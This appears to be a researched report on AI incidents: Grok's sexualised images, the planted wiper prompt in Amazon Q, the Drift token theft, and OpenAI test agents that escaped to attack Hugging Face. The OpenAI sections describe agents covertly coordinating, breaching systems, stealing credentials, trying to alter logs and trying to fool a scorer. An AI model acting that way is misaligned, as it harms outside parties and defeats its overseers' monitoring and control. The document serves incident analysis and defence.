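In the image case, X answered the British regulator's questions by the deadline. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he appreciated the steps xAI had taken but still ordered it to stop producing the images. xAI also restricted the separate Grok service in the United Kingdom after talks with the British regulator, which had said it had no power to investigate the creation of illegal images on that service.

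The company's main argument was that users who make illegal images are responsible for them. Users do choose the victim and write the request, which is a crime in many places. But the company decides what its model will refuse, and Grok's own account posted the results on X. When xAI blocked some of these requests in January, it showed that it could have done so earlier.

Musk also said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero". Bouchaud's figures do not disprove this, because they cover minimal clothing as well as nudity. But his denial did not address sexualised pictures of children who were not naked, which also concerned the authorities and can be illegal too.

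### What regulators and courts have done

| Place | First formal step in 2026 | Position at the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January |
| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | No finding by 14 October |
| California | Announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January | Still investigating on 17 February |
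| European Union | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | No decision by 3 December |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest because they blocked the whole chatbot without first trying to prove that anyone had broken the law. Indonesia's communications minister called the images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia lifted its block after X said it had added safety measures. The blocks quickly put pressure on the company, but they also took Grok away from people who had done nothing wrong. The governments may have restored access too early, since journalists reported on 26 January that they could still use Grok to undress people in images.

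In the United Kingdom, the media regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. Ofcom then began examining whether X had met its duties to assess the risk of illegal content before any significant change to its service, take steps to keep such content from users, and remove it swiftly once it knew of it (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have X blocked.

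On 14 October Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. If it finds a likely breach, it must first publish a provisional view and let X respond, so a penalty was still some way off nine months after the images spread. The investigation had already led to changes on both X and Grok. Ofcom discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this. SpaceXAI also stopped British users from creating or viewing pornographic images with the separate Grok service, and its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with those users.

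The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform in Europe. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

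Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or closely enough related to it to belong in X's risk assessment, though X could argue that Grok is a separate product that the reports did not need to cover. Whether Grok belonged in the reports may decide the case, because a company that leaves its chatbot out of its risk assessment has nothing to show that it prepared for the chatbot's failures. According to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, by early December 2026 the Commission had fined X once under the Act, €120 million in December 2025. That fine came before the Grok investigation began. Lawmakers moved faster than the investigators, and an EU ban on AI tools that create such images took effect in December 2026.

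On 16 January, California's attorney general formally demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the images. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) treats child sexual abuse material as a crime and says that xAI's practices also broke the state's civil laws. One of those laws, on deepfake pornography, had taken effect two weeks earlier. A month later, in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Bonta said that the investigation was continuing and that he was building a programme to hold AI companies accountable.

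Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Some of the people in the pictures have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a case against xAI in New York in January, after users altered photographs of her, including one from her childhood. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California over sexual images that a Grok user made from pictures of them. They are asking for damages and an order banning Grok from producing such images.

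## Assistants hijacked by outsiders: Amazon Q, Drift and Cline

Grok's failures came from xAI's own software and decisions, but outsiders can also turn a working AI product against its users. In July 2025 someone planted a destructive instruction in an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. In August, intruders used access tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot for sales and marketing teams, to copy data from its client companies. In February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorised release of Cline, another coding assistant. The US government's definition of a control incident excludes compromises such as these three.

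### A destructive instruction in an official release

Amazon Q Developer can write code and run commands on a programmer's computer. Its extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). An attacker exploited a weakness in an automated build system to get a key to the extension's source code, then added an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources until the computer was in "a near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly shipped the instruction in version 1.84.0.

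Zenity Labs, which sells security for AI agents, took the order of events in *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* from GitHub's public records. The times of the two bulletins come from AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

| Time in July 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The attacker adds the instruction to the source code |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
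| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon takes the attacker's code out of the source |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases a clean version, 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media reports the attack |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes a security bulletin |
| 26 July, 01:00 | AWS revises the bulletin |

Version 1.84.0 was the current release for about 31 hours. The attacker's code had been in the repository for four days when that version was released. Part of the code ran only in the final build, which hid it from Amazon's tests.

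AWS (2025) credited a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with reporting the weakness in CodeBuild, the build system, which AWS also sells to other companies. While investigating the report, AWS found that an attacker had already used the weakness against AWS's own code. AWS did not say when the report arrived, so the exact detection time is unknown. Detection took at most about 27 hours from the release, because Amazon was removing the code by then.

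Amazon had fixed the extension well before the press found out. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that the clean version followed a day later, but the GitHub timestamps contradict this. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* also dates the removal to 18 July.

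### Five days without a warning

Amazon repaired the extension quickly but did not tell users what had been wrong with the old version. The first public report, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, appeared more than four days after the clean release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) followed about 11 hours later.

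The attacker claimed to have deliberately made the instruction defective to see whether Amazon would "publicly own up to their bad security". The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* concluded that Amazon had failed that test. Software companies normally issue an advisory in such cases, and an earlier one from Amazon would have let customers check their computers immediately. A former AWS manager told The Information that the poor communication was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code. AWS spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record.

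AWS may have had a reason to keep quiet about CodeBuild, since other companies used it and the details could have helped attackers copy the method. But AWS could have told users to remove version 1.84.0 without revealing how the attacker got in.

AWS also changed its account of what had reached customers. It first said in the bulletin that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension, but said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. A spokesperson said the company had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted".

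Corey Quinn, an AWS expert quoted in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, argued that Amazon could not know this. The instruction told the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the user's own computer, where Amazon could not see it. His objection is much weaker if the error stopped the code on every computer, because Amazon could establish that by reading the code.

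However, accounts differ on how far the code got. The Stack reported that people could see the faulty instruction executing on customers' computers. *CodeBreach*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, also states that the code ran on users' machines but failed because of a typing error. These accounts could be consistent with Amazon's if the extension launched the command and the command then failed. None of them identifies a customer who lost data.

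AWS gave customers mixed advice. In the bulletin, it told them to remove every copy of version 1.84.0, including copies that other developers had adapted, and gave a digital fingerprint to identify the file. In the press statement, the spokesperson described the update as "an added precaution", so someone who read only that statement could reasonably have delayed updating.

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, wanted AWS to say when the attacker had obtained the key, what it gave access to, which repositories had been vulnerable and for how long, how AWS had found the attack, and what it had asked GitHub to delete. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing traces of the attacker's activity from public view. The deletions may have been part of the clean-up, but they made AWS's account harder for outsiders to check. Zenity searched GitHub's archives for the late-June request through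 which the attacker claimed to have gained access, but did not find it.

### How the Drift breach grew

Drift is a chatbot owned by Salesloft, a company that makes software for sales teams. It talked to visitors on clients' websites and connected to the clients' accounts with other services, such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Many of these connections relied on OAuth tokens, which are strings of characters that let one program use an account in another without asking for the password each time. Intruders whom Google tracks as UNC6395 got into Salesloft's GitHub account and then stole clients' tokens from Drift.

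| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruders have access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 to 18 August | They copy data from clients' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce announce that they have cancelled Drift's access to Salesforce |
| 26 August | The two companies announce the theft |
| 28 August | Google widens its warning, and Salesloft brings in investigators |
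| 2 September | Salesloft announces that it will take Drift offline |
| 5 September | Drift goes offline |
| 7 September | Salesloft discloses the GitHub intrusion |

The two companies cancelled the connections after detecting a security issue in Drift, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. They were right to do this before they knew how the intruders had got in, because it closed the route into clients' Salesforce accounts in one step. But they acted 12 days after the theft began and two days after the last known copying, so they could only prevent further losses. The public announcement that data had been taken came six days after the cancellation, although the companies may have told some clients privately before then.

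Salesloft at first assured customers that those who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm advising companies on the breach. This proved wrong on 28 August, when *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects to clients' email. It told clients to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Google cancelled the affected tokens and stopped Drift from connecting to Google Workspace, its email and office service, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*.

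Tokens for Drift's other connections may therefore have remained usable for eight days after the first cancellation. NIST's incident guidance warns against checking only the systems already known to be affected, and Salesloft made that kind of mistake in its early assurance. Once an intruder had reached the place where Drift kept its tokens, it was safer to assume that all of them had been stolen. Cancelling them all on 20 August would have cut off more clients, including some who had lost nothing, but it would also have protected clients whose exposure nobody had yet discovered.

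Elastic, a software company, was one of those clients. It received no notice that the breach had affected it, but investigated because it used Drift. Its Salesforce records were untouched, but it found that the intruders might have had access to one email account through Drift Email. A company that relied on the first announcement could have missed this.

Published counts of the victims measure different things. Cyber Jill's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, as referring to "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". TechTarget later wrote that the breach had affected more than 700, without the word "potentially". The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed an impact by early September. The larger figure covers companies that the intruders could have reached. Neither figure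 shows how many companies lost data, or how many of their customers' records the intruders took.

Salesloft brought in Mandiant, an investigation firm owned by Google, on 28 August, according to Hackread's *Salesloft Drift Breach Traced to GitHub Compromise and Stolen OAuth Tokens*. That was eight days after the first tokens were cancelled. Mandiant traced the intrusion back to March, but as of early September nobody had established how the intruders entered the GitHub account.

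Drift stayed online until 5 September, 16 days after it lost its access to Salesforce. Salesloft said a shutdown was the fastest way to review the whole application and make it more secure, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025). The shutdown removed the chatbot from clients' websites. A security specialist quoted by CyberScoop approved of the containment but complained that Salesloft had not said how the attacker got in.

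Salesloft's main sales platform came back sooner than Drift because the company had kept the two technically separate, and Mandiant confirmed that the intruders had not compromised the main platform. SecurityWeek reported that the platform's connection to Salesforce was working again on 7 September. On 13 September, Salesloft said in *Important Update Regarding Drift Security* (2025) that it was still working on Drift by replacing credentials, disabling parts of the application and adding stronger login checks.

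### Why stolen keys outlast the software

When a program presents a token, the service that issued it checks whether the token is valid, but usually cannot tell whether the rightful program or a thief is using it. *Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Neither that removal nor uninstalling the chatbot would by itself have stopped anyone who had copied a token, because a stolen token works until it expires or its issuer cancels it.

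Amazon had the same problem with its source code. Updating to version 1.85.0 removed the destructive instruction from users' computers, but did nothing about the key the attacker had used to plant it. AWS therefore cancelled and replaced the key before cleaning the code, because anyone who still held the old one could have tampered with the next release. Similarly, withdrawing an unauthorised release like Cline's protects people who have not installed it, but an attacker who can still publish can issue another.

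The company whose product failed often cannot cancel every key itself. In the Amazon and Drift cases, that power was spread among several organisations.

| What the attacker had or could use | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|
| Key to Amazon Q's source code | Amazon |
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | Google |
| API keys that clients had set up for Drift | Each client, with the service concerned |
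| Passwords and keys in the stolen records | Their owners, with the services that issued them |

An API key is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. Salesloft replaced the OAuth keys that it managed centrally, but clients who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to cancel those keys with each provider, CyberScoop reported. A late or unclear notice would therefore delay containment for those clients.

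The stolen records also contained passwords and keys, because customers sometimes paste them into requests for technical help, which companies store in Salesforce. The intruders searched the records for these secrets and took keys to Amazon's cloud and to the data service Snowflake. Cancelling Drift's token ended their access to Salesforce but did not disable the passwords and keys they had already found there.

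Client companies therefore had to run their own responses. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most of them searched the exposed records and warned customers whose secrets they found, but that it was too early to tell whether they had acted quickly enough. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them as a precaution, according to Particle.news' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline*.

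An intruder may also have prepared for the tokens to stop working. During their months in Salesloft's GitHub account, the intruders added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The security company Darktrace wrote in an analysis published by the Cloud Security Alliance that the intruders kept a separate identity so they could return if their tokens were cancelled. If a company replaces its keys while such an account is still active, the intruder may get the new ones too. The company also has to investigate to find and close the intruder's accounts.

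Matt Moore, a co-founder of the security company Chainguard, told The Stack that long-lived tokens are "liabilities waiting to be discovered". He recommended short-lived ones, which expire without anyone having to cancel them. They would have helped Amazon if the attacker held the token for long before using it, which was the subject of Bargury's first question. They would have helped less against an intruder who could return to the same place and collect a new one. A chatbot that runs around the clock also needs a way to renew its access, and a thief may be able to steal that too.

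In July, AWS had recommended, among other protections, a filter that lets only trusted people trigger an automatic build. In August, Wiz's researchers found a mistake in the filters on several of AWS's own repositories that let outsiders trigger builds. One repository held software that the AWS management website uses. Wiz reported the flaw on 25 August, and two days later AWS corrected the filters and cancelled the exposed key, according to Techzine's *CodeBreach enables takeover of AWS GitHub repositories*. AWS then audited its public build systems and said that nobody else had exploited the flaw.

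This time no harmful code reached a release, and AWS (2026) published an account that thanked the researchers for reporting the problem promptly. AWS responded quickly, and its audit went beyond the repositories in the report. But the mistake was in the same part of the development process that had failed a few weeks earlier, which gives some support to Bargury's suspicion that the July clean-up had been too narrow.

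### What a report on a hijacked agent should record

AWS and Salesloft both told the public roughly what had happened, but neither had a standard list of facts to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for compromised agents. The two lead authors, Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, drew on input from 23 experts in universities and industry. They call the scheme preliminary and leave open which parts should be compulsory.

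They start from the premise that an agent's failure can take many steps. An older AI system might go wrong in a single answer, which an investigator can study along with the question. An agent, however, may read a document containing an attacker's hidden instruction, save part of it to memory and act on it days later. The report should therefore reconstruct the agent's whole path, using its messages, the text it produced while reasoning, the sources of its outside information, and everything it read from or wrote to memory.

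The scheme also separates what an agent could do from what it did. A report would list the tools available to the agent and the ones it used, with the exact commands and the responses it received. It would also record both how much autonomy the agent was allowed and how much it had in practice. For example, an agent might have permission to work unsupervised even though a person approved the step that caused the harm. Where several agents worked together, investigators would need the messages between them and a record of which agent gave tasks to which.

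Another group of entries covers identity and access, including the tokens the agent used, whose permissions it was using, and who first gave it the task. These entries would have been the most useful in the Drift case, because the intruders used the chatbot's tokens to enter other services directly, so even a complete transcript of its conversations might have shown nothing unusual. In the Amazon case, the record of commands run on users' computers would have been more useful, since it could have shown how far the destructive instruction got.

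Companies have to collect much of this before anything goes wrong, because an agent's working context may vanish when it finishes a task. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and warn that this may be too short for a compromise that an attacker builds up gradually. The Drift intruders first entered Salesloft's GitHub account in March, and Salesloft cut off their access to Salesforce in late August. If the intruders had waited another month or two, logs deleted after six months might no longer have shown how the attack began.

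Detailed records create risks. A hijacked agent might alter its logs, and an attacker who knows what a report covers could design an attack that leaves no trace in it. Someone might also attack a company to force it to publish confidential information in the resulting report. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it discloses, and want the evidence kept in tamper-resistant storage. A report that printed a working token would give every reader the same access as the attacker, so it would be better to identify the token by a reference number and say when it was cancelled.

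## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's internal tests with reduced safeguards, not in a product. They left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Neither OpenAI nor an outside attacker had told them to do this, so it was a control incident, unlike the compromises of Amazon Q, Drift and Cline. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May, but the company did not discover what its agents had done until about a week after the attack ended.

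The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research model that it never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, played a smaller part.

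OpenAI's products have further protections, such as system prompts that tell an agent to stay within bounds. After the attack, the company tested how often its models broke into systems outside their task when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The tendency fell by a factor of more than 100, according to OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These early results from the company's own experiments suggest that customers faced a much smaller risk, but they don't apply to Hugging Face, because OpenAI had left these protections out of the original test.

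The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face later found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test (technical timeline, quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

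### Warning signs from May to July

In many of its training runs and tests, OpenAI had not given agents internet access or any way to contact each other. But from 12 May, agents left notes for one another on a shared server that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the server as a message board and agents using the internet without permission.

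On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared server and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had taken full control of the server, and they opened a security incident. They took the server offline, preserved its contents, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a replacement running early on 6 July. The repair closed the known route to control of the server and, as a side effect, wiped the message board.

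OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board. The responders had treated the incident as a break-in to one server, which made rebuilding the server a sensible response. But agents in separate tests had also been working together and looking for ways out, and rebuilding the server did not change the models that behaved this way.

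### Why nobody stopped the tests

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July, who could have kept the tests closed, did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. The company's responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, so OpenAI already had the information it needed to recognise the wider problem.

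OpenAI said that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. The company promised to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Without clear rules, each team could deal with the part it saw and take no further action.

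The June decision was probably easier to get wrong because this was a hacking test. Such tests produce activity that looks like an attack, so staff may take an alert as a sign only that the test is working. The on-call staff needed to know which targets the agents were allowed to attack, as well as whether they were attacking something.

OpenAI's two publications of 26 August assess these failures slightly differently. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter summary says they "should" have.

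### How Hugging Face found the intruders

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours later.

Hugging Face has not said at what hour it detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company did so "earlier this week". Staff probably stopped the attack on the Monday, when the recorded activity ended. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

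Hugging Face detected the attack using a language model that sorts real threats from the many security signals it receives each day. It then fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and confirmed that its published software was clean. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly, advising users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. At the time of the disclosure, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

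Hugging Face also used AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator pasting in malicious commands from an attacker writing them. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It advised other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. Running the model on their own computers would also keep stolen passwords in the logs from reaching an outside provider.

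Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not switch them off. It did not know whose they were and said publicly that it had not identified the model behind them.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had replaced a server that its own agents had taken over. Hugging Face's disclosure described an attack by an autonomous agent system, which gave OpenAI a reason to check its own tests as well as its data.

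At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of credentials inside its research network. By then the agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. The company says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had happened almost a week earlier, but investigating it led OpenAI back to that attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

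On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in, according to a timeline Willison built from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI announced its role in the attack on 21 July.

| Interval | From (UTC) | To (UTC) | Length |
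|---|---|---|---|
| First warning seen by staff to the July alert | Late May | 19 July | Nearly 8 weeks |
| Start of the break-in to OpenAI's alert | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert to the first stopped test runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert to telling Hugging Face | 19 July | 20 July | About 1 day |
| Alert to telling the public | 19 July | 21 July | About 2 days |

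The time to detect is longer if it is counted from the first harm to any outsider. On 9 July, more than ten days before the alert, the agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

The agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems during the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs. At 14:43 UTC they stole credentials that let them read 956 secrets from OpenAI's storage, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. They gained deeper control of OpenAI's network over the next two hours. Stopping the runs sooner would have prevented this, although it could no longer have helped Hugging Face.

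OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected its agents to the attack, and it told the public a day later. This compares well with Amazon's silence about its coding assistant. Disclosure was delayed because, for eight days, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

### Reuters' account and OpenAI's objection

The public first learned of this delay from the press. On 25 July, Reuters reported in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) that OpenAI had noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it. Someone familiar with the matter said Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

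OpenAI's technical report later confirmed Reuters' main finding but differed on smaller points. Reuters' sources dated the first contact between the companies to on or around 20 July, but OpenAI had enquired as a customer three days earlier. The sources also dated the escape attempt to around 9 July, but agents had already been online the day before. The spokeswoman may have had such details in mind, but she did not name them, which left readers to wonder whether the central claim was wrong.

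Reuters also reported that agents had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, which is consistent with the message board the company described in August. One source said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of the models. Reuters could not establish whether the notes or the disconnected monitoring were related to the attack.

### The monitors that were not running

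Before the attack, OpenAI had automatic monitors that checked a model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem) for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its large training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI said it had concentrated more on internal coding than on research work.

The purpose of the test explains why OpenAI removed some safeguards, but not why it left the monitors off. A classifier that refuses to help with hacking would hide how well the model can hack. A monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person doesn't limit the agents, so OpenAI could have used one and still measured what they could do. Monitoring does cost money, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives an estimate that the expanded system adds 20% to the computing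 work of running the models.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that an attack on an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". An alarm on 9 or 10 July might have given OpenAI time to stop the runs.

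But OpenAI made this claim after an investigation during which it had improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. A detector tuned on one attack should do well when its makers replay that attack, so the result does not show how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also did not report a false alarm rate with the result.

An earlier alarm would have helped only if the people on duty had acted on it, and a replay also cannot show whether they would have. When staff received a real alert on 27 June, they found the agents responsible and let the run continue.

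The monitors also depend on records that the agents cannot alter. Many agents tried to change or disguise the logs of their own actions. OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors read, but a future model might succeed or stop writing its intentions down.

### Stopping the runs and locking away the model

OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July, UTC. Early on 20 July, its responders closed 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Later that day, the company blocked ExploitGym completely and cut its research systems' connections to the internet. These steps revoked credentials and, in effect, switched off a product feature. The company took them before it understood the full extent of the attack.

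Containing the models took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the known work involving the research model's family and locked its weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and models derived from it. It moved the weights to restricted storage instead of deleting them, which kept them available to investigators.

On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. A developer may keep many saved versions of a model from different stages of training, and it needs a complete list of them to be sure that a withdrawal has worked.

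Quarantine does not correct the training that produced the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed that training, it found that models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating. In one case, an agent told to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Rewarding the agent for the right answer made similar behaviour more likely later. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the training rewarded a result without checking how the model got it.

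The test made matters worse by giving agents tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents that could spend longer on a task were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help.

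### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's new escalation rule reverses the choice its on-call staff made in June. When monitors detect a possible violation of an important security limit, they page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The June alert was accurate because the agents were scanning OpenAI's network. Responders confirmed this but judged that the run could continue. Under the new rule, confirming an alert of that severity would be a reason to pause the run.

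The rule could also have helped on 19 July. If staff had received the 12:03 alert at once and paused the agents 30 minutes later, the runs would have stopped more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. Even if the first notice had taken another half hour, the limit OpenAI aims for, the pause would have come in time.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model it was then preparing to release, the requirement covers all tool use. But a person must still answer the page and make the decision. In August the company was still building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responded, and tools to halt all runs of a given kind at once. Agents running overnight can do a great deal in 30 minutes, so the automatic stop may matter more than the deadline.

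### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some others refused, according to OpenAI, and at times an agent tried to stop the transfer of private data.

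The three reviewers found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected the common explanation that the agents had wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they mistakenly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The attack did nothing to raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

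The reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had planned two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them more complete records. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the researchers spent almost all their time on the last week of that period. They did not examine the warnings in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. They were also not asked to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, so no independent party has checked what the monitors would have caught.

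OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report. The reviewers said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside reviewers had affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing.

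The reviewers saw unedited reasoning that companies rarely share, so their findings about the agents are strong evidence. Their report cannot show whether OpenAI responded well. Fortune (2026) reported that critics asked why OpenAI had not stopped the test and paused training after it found the message board, but the reviewers had no authority to investigate that question.

### How the public account changed

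OpenAI published its first statement two days after the alert, and some of it needed correcting. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions, which Hugging Face also believed. In August, OpenAI's technical report still described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while the summary published with it explained the agents' interest in the scorer.

The July statement also described the main model as "pre-release", which made it sound like an upcoming product. A week later the company clarified that it was an internal prototype and that no model planned for release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The later report added that a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, had regained control of the shared server on 19 July. This did not contradict the clarification, which covered only Hugging Face, but the clarification could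 easily have reassured readers more than the facts justified.

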